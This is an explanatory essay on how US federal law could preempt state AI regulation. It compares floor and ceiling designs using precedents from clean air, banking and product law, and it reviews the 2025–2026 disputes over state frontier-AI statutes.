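# Federal floors and ceilings: what clean air, pipeline, telecom and driverless-car law suggest for dividing AI regulation between Washington and the states

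## What preemption is and where the dispute over AI stands

In the United States, both Congress and the states can make law on most subjects, and a single company often has to obey both. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when state law conflicts. Within limits, Congress chooses how much state law a federal statute displaces. It has made different choices for clean air, pipelines, telecommunications and automobiles, and has sometimes revised them. Since 2025, Congress, the White House and the states have been fighting over how much state law on artificial intelligence the federal government should displace.

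### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can explicitly override state law in a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services.

Where a statute has no such clause, courts may still infer that Congress meant to displace state law. Under field preemption, federal law covers a whole subject and excludes the states from it. A Duke University guide (2022) lists two signs of this, which are legislation so complete that a state has nothing to add and a federal interest that dominates the subject. Nuclear safety is the standard example. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, though it let California block new plants on economic grounds.

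Conflict preemption covers narrower clashes. Sometimes nobody could obey both the federal and the state law. In 1963 the Supreme Court gave the example of a federal rule against selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state rule against selling them with less than 8. More often a company could obey both laws, but the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to do. Massachusetts once penalized companies bidding for state contracts if they did business with Burma. Congress then passed its own sanctions and gave the president discretion to adjust them, and in 2000 the Court struck down the Massachusetts law because it undercut that discretion.

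Obstruction is the hardest category to define. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer, counts a state law as an obstacle if it interferes with a federal aim of setting a regulatory ceiling, so a court can find a ceiling in a statute that never mentions one.

### Floors, ceilings and the designs in between

To illustrate the terms, suppose Congress caps an emission at 10 units. One state has a stricter cap of 6, and another has a looser cap of 12.

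| Federal design | What it means | The state cap of 6 | The state cap of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | A federal minimum that states may exceed | Stands | Gives way to 10 |
| Ceiling | A federal standard that displaces stricter state rules as well as weaker ones | Gives way to 10 | Gives way to 10 |
| Ceiling with waiver | A ceiling from which the federal government may excuse a state | Stands if the state gets permission | Gives way to 10 |
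| Ceiling with savings clause | A ceiling that leaves named kinds of state law alone | Depends on the clause | Depends on the clause |
| Moratorium | A bar on state rules for a set time | Suspended | Suspended |

"Strict" here means a lower number, so a floor is a minimum of protection and not a minimum of emissions.

A savings clause protects only what it lists. If it preserves lawsuits for damages, both state caps are still preempted, but a resident injured by a factory emitting 9 units can sue and argue that emitting 9 was careless. If it preserves state rules for schools, the cap of 6 still applies inside school buildings but nowhere else. The moratorium works as a temporary ceiling if a federal cap of 10 is in force. If there is no federal cap, companies in both states may emit as much as they like until the moratorium expires.

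Congress can also set its cap of 10 without mentioning the states. A factory that emits 12 then breaks federal law, even if the looser state's cap allows it. The stricter state's cap will probably survive, because a factory that emits 6 obeys both governments. But a court could still find that cap preempted if it decides that Congress meant 10 as a balance that states should not disturb.

In such cases, courts often begin from a presumption against preemption. The Supreme Court stated in 1947 that in subjects states have traditionally regulated, such as health and safety, federal law does not displace state law unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress." The presumption has weakened since. In 2016 the Court declined to apply it to a statute with an express preemption clause and looked only to the clause's ordinary wording. As a result, courts give an explicit federal ceiling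 a neutral reading, while anyone who argues that an old statute implicitly displaces a new state law starts at a disadvantage. So far, the federal government has had to make this harder argument about AI.

### Congress may not simply order states to stop

Congress also may not issue commands to the states themselves, a practice lawyers call commandeering. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this limit in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A 1992 federal law had made it unlawful for states to authorize sports betting, and the sports leagues sued New Jersey after it repealed part of its own ban. New Jersey won, with seven justices agreeing on the central holding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering*, the Court reasoned that the law dictated what state legislatures could do and so put them under Congress's direct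 control. Congress may still regulate people and companies, and state law gives way where it conflicts with that regulation.

The rule is easier to satisfy than it first appears, because giving a company a freedom counts as regulating it. The Court's example was the airline statute. Its wording is addressed to the states, but it satisfies the rule because its effect is to give airlines a right to set fares and routes subject only to federal constraints.

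A ban on state AI laws with no federal rules attached falls somewhere between the gambling act and the airline act. Its defenders can argue that it gives AI companies a federal right to build and sell their products free of state rules. Opponents can answer that airlines remained under federal regulation after 1978, whereas this ban would be only an instruction to the states. No court has had to choose between these readings, because no AI moratorium has become law. A drafter would be safer putting some federal duty on the companies, however light, and attaching the preemption to that.

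### The AI dispute, from the moratorium to the new House

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace them. The Senate's version made the ban a condition of federal broadband money, which avoids a conflict with *Murphy* because a state can refuse the money. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision (Tech Policy Press, 2026).

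State legislators took the vote to mean they could proceed. That same month the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described frontier AI bills pending in California, New York and Michigan, the Michigan one by a Republican.

President Donald Trump then tried to get by executive action what Congress had refused, signing Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence," on December 11, 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain how existing federal law preempts some of them, and directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform national law. Bullock (2025), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who had analyzed a leaked draft three weeks earlier, found the signed version virtually identical in substance.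 The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noticed one real change: the final order limits what the national law should displace, leaving subjects such as child safety rules and a state's own purchases of AI to the states.

An executive order directs federal agencies but does not repeal state statutes, so the task force still has to persuade a judge. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought the task force's likely theories could meet significant obstacles in court. One theory is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. The Daily Signal's *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* challenges this theory, though the outlet is conservative and might have been expected to support the order. It cites the Supreme Court's 2023 decision upholding California's rules on pork from out-of-state farms. Under that decision, the core of the doctrine is a ban on discrimination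 against out-of-state businesses, and state AI laws generally treat local and outside companies alike. Free speech looks like a more promising ground, at least against laws that compel a company to publish or alter something.

In March 2026 the White House followed up with its National Policy Framework for AI, a set of recommendations for the statute the order had called for. These recommendations do not displace state laws unless Congress enacts them.

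Colorado was the administration's main target. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies that build or use AI for decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care against discrimination. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, sued to block the act, and the Justice Department intervened, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Colorado's legislature replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. It is hard to say how much federal pressure contributed, because the governor had reservations about the act from the day he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

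The FTC nevertheless built its argument on that act in a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, published in July 2026. The statement relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter (2026), another law firm, explains that the commission would use Section 5 against companies that distort their systems' outputs toward undisclosed aims instead of what users request or reasonably expect. The FTC argues that if a state forces a company to distort truthful outputs, the company deceives its customers by complying, so the state law must give way. The FTC (2026) says a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

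The argument has a gap because Section 5 prohibits deception, and a company that tells its users how a state law shapes its product is not obviously deceiving them. If disclosure cures the problem, the company can obey both laws. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued in comments to the commission that Section 5 cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that the statement would make the commission a judge of which outputs are accurate enough. Tech Policy Press found no meaningful argument for implied preemption in the statement. Comments closed on July 31.

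None of this has slowed the states much. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described them as increasingly doing what the president had warned them against six months earlier. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

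Congress is the only body that can certainly preempt state AI laws. In June a bipartisan House draft proposed displacing them for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Democrats then won the House in November with at least 258 seats, by the count in PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), the party's largest majority since 1992. When the new House meets in January 2027, a preemption bill will need Democratic support to pass it and, barring a veto override, Trump's signature to become law. CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026) predicts a clash with the administration over oversight, among other issues. That Congress looks unlikely to pass a ceiling with weak federal duties, and Trump, who has spent a year opposing state rules, could veto a floor.

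### What California, New York and Illinois require

The state laws that matter most to the largest AI companies cover frontier developers, which train the most capable models. Three states have enacted such a law.

California went first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The policy group Center Forward (2026) notes that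 the act also protects employee whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The New Republic quotes part of the act's definition of "catastrophic," which sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives one customer bad medical advice is outside the act.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025. The version the legislature passed in June went further than California's SB 53 and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the text close to California's. New York's law still differs in setting a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting safety incidents and in creating a state office to oversee the developers. Illinois enacted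 SB 315, which added audits, in mid-2026.

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, describes the three as a deliberately coordinated set with shared definitions and core duties, with transparency coming from California, incident reports and an oversight office from New York, and audits from Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) raises the possibility of a de facto national standard. These states have not set different limits, like the caps of 6 and 12 in the invented example. One company can satisfy all three by publishing a framework, reporting incidents by the shorter deadline and submitting to the audit.

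This weakens the complaint that companies must meet a patchwork of differing state rules at once, but only for this small group of companies and this kind of risk. State rules on hiring software, chatbots or synthetic images are not coordinated in this way, and a start-up is far more likely to be subject to those. The frontier laws are also not demanding. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already say they do, though a developer that breaks its own published promises now also breaks the law. Because the duties are mostly compelled disclosures, they are also open to the free speech challenge that the December order contemplates.

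### The White House review of new models

The federal government examines frontier models before release, but the legal basis for this review is too thin to supply the national standard that is otherwise missing. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to test the hacking ability of AI models in a classified process and to design a voluntary framework for the strongest, the "covered frontier models." A developer that joins gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and helps the government choose those partners. The order cites the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but names no statute that empowers the government to review AI models. It also disclaims any mandatory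 licensing.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump had little choice about the disclaimer, because a compulsory permit would need an existing or new statute, and courts would quickly block one imposed without it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the weaknesses of the voluntary design: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and 30 days may be too short.

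On June 12, ten days after the signing, the government used other means to restrict AI models. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The letter relied on two parts of export control law: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology, and a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China.

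Both fit badly, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. Export rules also apply to a foreigner inside the United States only when someone releases controlled technology to that person, and a user who only asks questions and reads the answers never sees the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce's reply is that access may still leak the technology, because rivals can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. According to the essay, this reply probably fails because the same rules exempt finished software that an expert could, with effort, reverse engineer. A company filed suit on June 23.

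The pressure worked regardless of the law. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the government later approved Mythos 5 for some American organizations that run critical infrastructure. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received clearance for a broad release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. That is contestable, since OpenAI agreed to the request and nobody has shown what would have happened if it had refused. But any developer could see what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

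The administration reportedly finished the framework in August and kept it private. In October, two Democratic senators asked about industry influence on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*), and a week later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not determine which models it covered. Whatever the framework's terms, a court would have little reason to find that a voluntary program conflicts with SB 53 or similar state laws, because a developer can give federal testers a model for 30 days and also publish the safety framework that California requires.

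## The case for a single national standard

A single national rule requires an act of Congress, and the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the one the administration wants. Congress would replace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" with a "minimally burdensome national standard." States could no longer regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when other people use their models to break the law.

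The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobby for such a ceiling. Two think tanks, the Center for Data Innovation and the free-market R Street Institute, have supplied much of the argument for it. Support crosses party lines to some extent. Frazier and Thierer's R Street paper, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), lists Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, among the backers of the ten-year ban. Tech companies have nevertheless lost in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

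Their case consists of four arguments:

1. **Cost.** A developer sells one model in every state. Each state rule that differs from the rest adds a compliance cost that does not shrink with the size of the company. So differing rules multiply the cost of selling the model, and small companies suffer most.
2. **Spillover**, meaning the effect of one state's rule on people elsewhere. A company that cannot cheaply build a version for each state builds for the strictest large one. People in other states did not elect that legislature. So one or two states govern a country that never voted for them.
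3. **Expertise.** Judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid takes classified information and rare specialists. Federal agencies have them and state governments mostly do not. So the rules on such risks should be federal.
4. **Permanence.** Nobody yet knows which AI rules work. A law, once passed, acquires officials and advocates with reasons to keep it. So states should not legislate early, because their mistakes will last.

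### What differing rules would cost

In *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (Center for Data Innovation), Castro grants that the largest technology companies would gain from a single rule. But those companies are also best able to hire the lawyers that fifty rules would require. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) makes the same point and adds that these companies' compliance departments are bigger than entire start-ups.

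Suppose each distinct rule costs a developer $200,000 a year to meet, and that a large developer has revenue of $10 billion and a small one has $5 million.

| Rules in force | Yearly cost to either company | Share of the large developer's revenue | Share of the small developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national rule | $200,000 | 0.002% | 4% |
| Ten states with ten different rules | $2,000,000 | 0.02% | 40% |
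| Ten states, with 65% of the work reusable from one to the next | $830,000 | 0.008% | 17% |
| Ten states with the same rule, and a $5,000 filing in each state after the first | $245,000 | 0.002% | 5% |

Ten different rules would probably put the small developer out of business and barely affect the large one. But the small developer spends 2,000 times the share of revenue that its rival does in every row, including the first. A national rule would lower the small developer's costs without reducing this disadvantage. An exemption would reduce it, and California's SB 53 already exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties.

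The jump from 4 percent to 40 depends on the assumption that the ten rules differ in substance, so that work done for one state is useless in the next. In June 2025, Frazier and Thierer cited bills pending in New York and Illinois as examples of such rules, which they thought would burden developers with custom reports and audits. Both states have since aligned their laws with California's, so that example is now much closer to the bottom row. The uncoordinated state rules on hiring software or chatbots are better examples for the argument.

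The 65 percent in the table comes from *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for a unified Canadian compliance framework and the closest thing to a measurement of the burden of differing AI rules. It draws on 15 organizations, ten of them public bodies, that work under several Canadian jurisdictions at once. Complying separately with each took them 12 to 16 weeks per AI system, and 60 to 70 percent of the content in the resulting documents was the same. That overlap may save less work than it appears to, because each jurisdiction wanted a different structure and vocabulary. The sample is also small, and the proposal's appeal depends on separate compliance being burdensome.

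### What the American estimates measure

The American figures are much larger, but they mostly measure something else. The Chamber's Crenshaw and Richards (2025) warn that state AI rules could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output nationwide by 2030. They extrapolated from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a study of Colorado's 2024 act from the Common Sense Institute, a think tank that promotes free enterprise. Young and colleagues assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries, including finance, housing and health care. Using a commercial model of the state's economy, they estimated a loss of roughly 40,000 jobs in 2030. They say they chose 1 percent as a cautious figure because data were scarce. Crenshaw and Richards say the study projects a 1 percent fall in productivity, apparently the same number,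 and apply it to the whole country.

So the estimated job losses follow from an assumption. A second problem matters more for preemption. The Chamber imagined every state with Colorado's law, so the rules in its scenario do not differ between states. A federal ceiling copied from Colorado's law would cost just as much. Crenshaw and Richards have estimated the cost of a strict rule, which is a reason to want a lenient one, whether state or federal.

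The Colorado Sun opinion column *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) cites another estimate for Colorado, of $5.5 billion in lost output and about 30,000 lost jobs. That estimate also comes from Young and colleagues, who started from research on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. After that law took effect, the average venture capital deal raised about 40 percent less money. They estimated that a 40 percent fall in Colorado's venture capital alone would cost 764 jobs in 2030. They reached 30,359 by assuming that the growth of the state's whole technology sector would also shrink by 40 percent. The European law is also a single rulebook for the whole union. Colorado has since narrowed the act they modeled, and the remaining duty is disclosure, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic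 AI* (2026).

ACT (2025), a trade group for small technology companies, cites a European figure that compliance makes up 17 percent of the total cost of building an AI system subject to regulation. That figure covers the cost of being regulated and does not compare the cost of one set of rules with that of several. CCIA expects preemption to bring the federal government an extra $561 billion in revenue, an estimate that starts from the growth people expect from a technology comparable to electricity.

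California's own forecasts are more concrete. The state estimated that its rules on automated decisions would cost $835 million in the first year and at most $250 million a year afterwards, and that its rules on risk assessments would cost $207 million and then at most $62 million a year. The state averaged low, medium and high scenarios, and *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes it for not giving a separate upper bound. Crenshaw and Richards estimate that a small Californian business would pay nearly $16,000 a year, though their figure includes new privacy and cybersecurity requirements. Because these forecasts cover only one state, measuring the cost of a patchwork would require comparing a company that meets several states' rules with a similar company that meets one state's.

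### When a ceiling corrects a failure that states cannot fix

Even if the costs are real, it doesn't follow that Congress should bar stricter state rules, since all regulation has costs and states may think the protection is worth them. Law professors Glicksman and Levy (2007) propose a test in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation*. They first ask whether states, each acting sensibly for its own residents, would together produce a result that is bad for the country. If so, they ask whether the states would regulate too little or too much, because a ceiling can't fix too little regulation. They apply the test to five familiar reasons for federal environmental law.

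| Reason for federal law | What states do if left alone | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution crosses borders | Regulate too little, because neighbors bear the harm | A floor |
| The federal government has more money and knowledge | Regulate too little, for lack of means | A floor, and a ceiling only where the country must bargain as one |
| States compete for industry | Regulate too little, to attract factories | A floor |
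| Goods sold nationally need uniform rules | Adopt rules that differ, which raises costs | Possibly a ceiling |
| Everyone wants a facility built somewhere else | Regulate too much, to drive it away | Possibly a ceiling |

Under this test, whoever proposes a ceiling must name a problem that leads states to regulate too much, or one in which the differences between state rules do the harm. Solving that problem must be a central reason for the federal law, and Congress should state it in the statute. A general wish to reduce burdens is not enough, because opponents of any strict state rule can find such a wish in almost every statute. Glicksman and Levy are most suspicious of a ceiling where the federal government has not regulated, because neither government then protects residents. They accept that Congress may deliberately choose to have no rules, provided it does so by passing a law.

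The cost argument is strongest on this test. Glicksman and Levy think uniformity matters most for mass-produced goods that move between states, such as cars, and much less for factories, which stay in one place. An AI model is more like a car, while the data center that runs it is more like a factory, and the White House would leave the data center's location to state zoning law. A Denver landlord's use of tenant-screening software is harder to classify, because the software is sold nationally but the decision and the tenant are both in Colorado.

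History supports the argument that one state's rules can impose costs on people in other states. In 1967 a House committee acknowledged that carmakers could build every car to the strictest state's standard, but objected that buyers everywhere would then pay for a benefit to one region. Congress settled on two permitted standards, its own and California's. Castro adds that states led by either party could cause the problem, because a conservative state could dictate how chatbots discuss abortion as easily as a liberal one could. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* names California and New York as the main sources of onerous rules.

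This argument is weaker for frontier AI. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its legislators answer to many of the people who would bear the costs of a bad rule. Glicksman and Levy treat such local costs as a safeguard. The benefits of regulation also cross state lines. If California's law prevents a catastrophe, Texans gain without having paid for it, which is a reason to expect states to regulate too little.

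The spillover complaint is also in tension with the complaint about cost. A company that builds a single product for the strictest state has only one rule to meet, so its costs do not multiply. Both complaints hold at once only if each state demands something different and the company builds all of it into the product everywhere.

Federal expertise is a weaker reason for a ceiling than it first appears. Castro is right that Congress weighs national security and relations with China, and that state legislatures have little reason to. But Glicksman and Levy argue that superior federal knowledge mainly justifies research that the states can then use. International negotiations are an exception, because a state with its own limits on AI training might weaken the federal government's bargaining position on such limits. Glicksman and Levy also suggest that poorly informed states might over-regulate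 out of unfounded fear. They found no environmental statute that relied on this argument, but an AI statute could. The argument would be more persuasive if federal experts were going to write the rules, but the White House asks Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI. It wants the national security agencies to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers.

Permanence does not fit the test, because a mistaken federal law is also hard to undo and applies to everyone. Castro's own example, the European Union, is already trying to unwind parts of its AI law, and Colorado has replaced its act. Both cases suggest that legislatures can reverse course, though perhaps not in time. The Colorado Sun column cites a report that companies rethought their plans to invest in Colorado after the act passed, but the report comes from the foundation of the state's Chamber of Commerce, which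 is not a neutral party. Even if the report is right, it is an argument for waiting that applies to Washington as well as the states.

### What the defenders concede

Few defenders of a ceiling want states to leave AI alone entirely. The White House would let them enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, and set rules for their own use of AI. Castro would let them regulate how AI is used, for example by schools and police, but not how developers build it. He compares this to bicycles, where states require helmets but don't regulate the bicycle's design.

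Supporters of a single national standard disagree about whether a federal ceiling on state law must come with federal rules. Crenshaw and Richards say that the answer "isn't to abandon oversight" and ask for federal standards that protect consumers. The White House proposes some duties, including age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm among minors, but nothing comparable to California's SB 53 for catastrophic risks. Frazier and Thierer see no need for new federal rules. They point out that Congress removed state barriers to telecommunications competition in 1996 and state taxes on internet access in 1998 without putting new regimes in their place, and that existing law on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply to AI. Castro says that preemption means one set of rules rather than none, but he would preempt state laws before Congress has written the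 federal rules.

Much of the case therefore depends on whether four conditions hold. First, state rules would have to differ in substance and keep differing. Glicksman and Levy think states rarely harmonize their laws fully on their own, though the frontier laws are a partial counterexample. Second, varying a model from state to state would have to be expensive, which is less obvious for software than for cars. Third, the costs would have to reach small developers, who are exempt from the heaviest duties in California. Fourth, Congress would have to write the national rule and keep it current, although its bills for a national driverless-car standard have repeatedly failed. Castro expects preemption itself to get everyone to negotiate, because advocates could no longer take their proposals to a friendly state legislature. But companies would have less reason to negotiate, because they would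 already have the preemption they wanted.

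## The case for a federal minimum that states may exceed

Supporters of a floor doubt that Congress or a federal agency would write a good AI rule the first time and keep it current. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether anyone else may act in the meantime. *Asymmetrical Regulation*, by the law professor Buzbee (2007), sets out the fullest theory of this view, with pollution and dangerous products in mind.

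### Why the two designs are not mirror images

A floor guards against too little regulation and a ceiling against too much, but Buzbee thinks the choice between them should also take into account what happens after the rule is in place. Take the federal cap of 10 again, and suppose new research finds that only 6 is safe. Under a floor, a state can move to 6 the next year and others can study the results, while under a ceiling every state stays at 10 until the federal government changes the rule. Buzbee therefore prefers to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice." It excludes legislatures that want stricter rules and sometimes juries, who may hear evidence that the regulator never saw.

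Free-market advocates reply that this is the purpose of a ceiling, because manufacturers can plan around one known rule. Buzbee responds by asking why anyone would trust one institution, deciding once, to choose the right rule.

His asymmetry applies only when the federal rule is too lax. Suppose the research had found that 14 is safe. Under either design, no state could relax the federal cap of 10, so a floor would lock in an overly strict rule as firmly as a ceiling would. A floor doesn't protect against Congress overreacting to an AI accident, though that risk may be a reason to set the floor low.

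### Why a lone regulator goes wrong

Legislators can misjudge a rule from the start. In 2009, Buzbee's *State Greenhouse Gas Regulation, Federal Climate Change Legislation, and the Preemption Sword* examined the climate bill then before Congress, which would have capped national emissions and let companies trade allowances to emit. Buzbee expected the cap to be too lax, because members of Congress trade concessions for votes, and the House bill already gave allowances away instead of auctioning them. Scientific understanding was also changing. Until a few years earlier, few people had paid attention to emissions from cattle or soot from inefficient stoves. Buzbee granted that the law might also over-regulate risks that turned out to be minor, a mistake that states cannot fix by exceeding a federal minimum. The bill died in the Senate, so his prediction about the cap was never tested.

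Rules also become outdated, and officials have little reason to reopen them. Buzbee argued in *Preemption Hard Look Review, Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship* that an official who admits a mistake invites criticism and gains little. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule also resist changing it. The law professor Thomas McGarity gives an example in *Scholar/Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption, Part Two*, a conversation with Buzbee published by the Center for Progressive Reform, a network of scholars who favor stronger regulation. The federal standard for flammable clothing was then more than 50 years old, and a sheet of newspaper could pass it.

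The lawyer Untereiner (2007), testifying to the Senate, listed flammable fabrics among the subjects where federal uniformity had worked as intended, along with cars, recreational boats, pesticides, cigarettes and medical devices. He argued that federal rules for these products spared national manufacturers the burden of differing state rules on labels and design. He and McGarity can both be right, since a uniform standard may be cheap to obey and badly out of date. A floor offers no uniformity above the minimum, and McGarity accepts this. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar/Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption*, he calls the lost uniformity "well worth the gain in protection," though he doesn't quantify the loss or the gain. Federal pipeline standards offer a test of how much harm a slow-moving ceiling can do.

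A federal ceiling also increases the danger of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, because the industry needs to win over only one government. The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* describes how the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped states from enforcing their consumer protection laws against those banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Lisa Madigan, then attorney general of Illinois, told the official inquiry that the office was zealous in thwarting the states and lax in protecting consumers. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which provides that a state consumer law does not conflict with the act merely because it protects consumers more.

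Madigan was one of the officials the rule had shut out, and lenders that states could still police also made many of the bad loans. It is therefore uncertain how much of the crisis the states would have prevented. The episode better supports the narrower point that a federal agency can block state enforcement without replacing it.

Finally, Buzbee thinks that a single regulator learns less. States that keep their authority can try different methods, employ people who know the subject and catch violations that federal inspectors miss. But he does not claim that more regulators always mean more protection. When many governments could act, each may wait for another and the public may not know whom to press, or several may duplicate one another's work.

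Michael Greve, a legal scholar, thinks this school takes such drawbacks far too lightly. In *Preemption Choice*, his review of the essay collection of the same name that Buzbee edited, he objects that a company selling nationwide would face at least 51 regulators for any product. He adds that state officials and jurors have distorted incentives of their own, and that their combined demands may be excessive. Buzbee says in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar/Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption, Part Four* that the book's contributors included scholars affiliated with the conservative Federalist Society and still largely agreed. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Buzbee set out to collect arguments against preemption.

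### When "stricter" has no clear meaning

McGarity's main reason for a federal minimum, which Glicksman and Levy also list, is that it stops states from competing for industry by offering weak rules. A federal minimum also leaves states free to do more, as California and Connecticut have done on air quality. Both functions depend on being able to tell which of two rules is stricter. That is easy when the rules are numbers on one scale, but AI rules often are not.

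Suppose a federal law requires chatbot companies to keep records of conversations for a year, so that investigators can trace how someone came to harm. A state then requires companies to delete the records after 30 days to protect users' privacy. The state rule gives more privacy and less accountability, so it is neither above nor below the federal one. A company cannot obey both, and the federal law overrides the state rule even if Congress intended only a floor. The Dodd-Frank formula works better because it names the people whose protection counts, but it does not settle this case, since the same users benefit from both rules.

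Courts can also find that a state law conflicts with federal law when the state is clearly trying to do more than federal law requires. Under the federal acid rain program, power plants buy and sell allowances to emit sulfur dioxide. New York tried to restrict sales to plants in upwind states, whose pollution drifts back over New York. The Clean Air Act expressly lets states adopt stricter limits, but in 2003 a federal appeals court struck down the restriction because it interfered with the trading method Congress had chosen.

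Buzbee argued that a savings clause has to be specific and that the statute should explain why Congress wants to keep state law. Drafters of a floor clause, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable models, also have to define which state laws it preserves. Buzbee would send claims that state and federal law conflict to a committee of federal and state officials, which would take evidence on the actual burden before any court ruled. This might suit AI, where companies often say that state rules are burdensome and seldom measure the burden. But it would add a stage to every dispute, and a small developer might prefer a quick answer from a judge.

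### How state laws bring industry to Congress

Castro, who argues for a ceiling, expects preemption to make everyone negotiate. Hills (2007), in *Against Preemption*, argues nearly the reverse. Congress governs a large and varied population, so its members tend to avoid divisive subjects, leave them to agencies and concentrate on helping constituents. State laws that regulate business disrupt this habit because the affected companies ask Congress to displace them with a federal law. People who want to keep state law have a less consistent incentive to lobby than companies do. If companies already have preemption, the subject may never reach Congress. Hills concludes that courts should be slow to read preemption into unclear statutes. His argument applies even to clumsy state laws, since they also put the issue on the agenda.

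Some evidence supports this mechanism. Vogel (2022), in *The Politics of Preemption*, describes four cases: vehicle emissions, appliance efficiency, chemical safety and labels on genetically modified food. In each, states regulated first, despite business opposition. Companies facing several state rules then accepted stronger federal standards in return for limits on what states could add.

These cases support keeping state authority until Congress acts. But they complicate the argument for a floor as the final settlement, because the companies accepted stronger standards in order to get preemption. If Congress rules out a ceiling from the start, it gives up the main thing it can offer them. So the Hills argument may favor a floor today and a negotiated ceiling later that imposes real duties.

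State pressure does not always produce a bargain, either. Californians adopted a privacy law by ballot initiative in 2020, and technology companies have complained of a patchwork ever since. Five years later, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Center for American Progress, 2025), Alvarez blames the companies, which often opposed bills that would have given them uniform rules. Another possible explanation is that the patchwork cost them less than they said.

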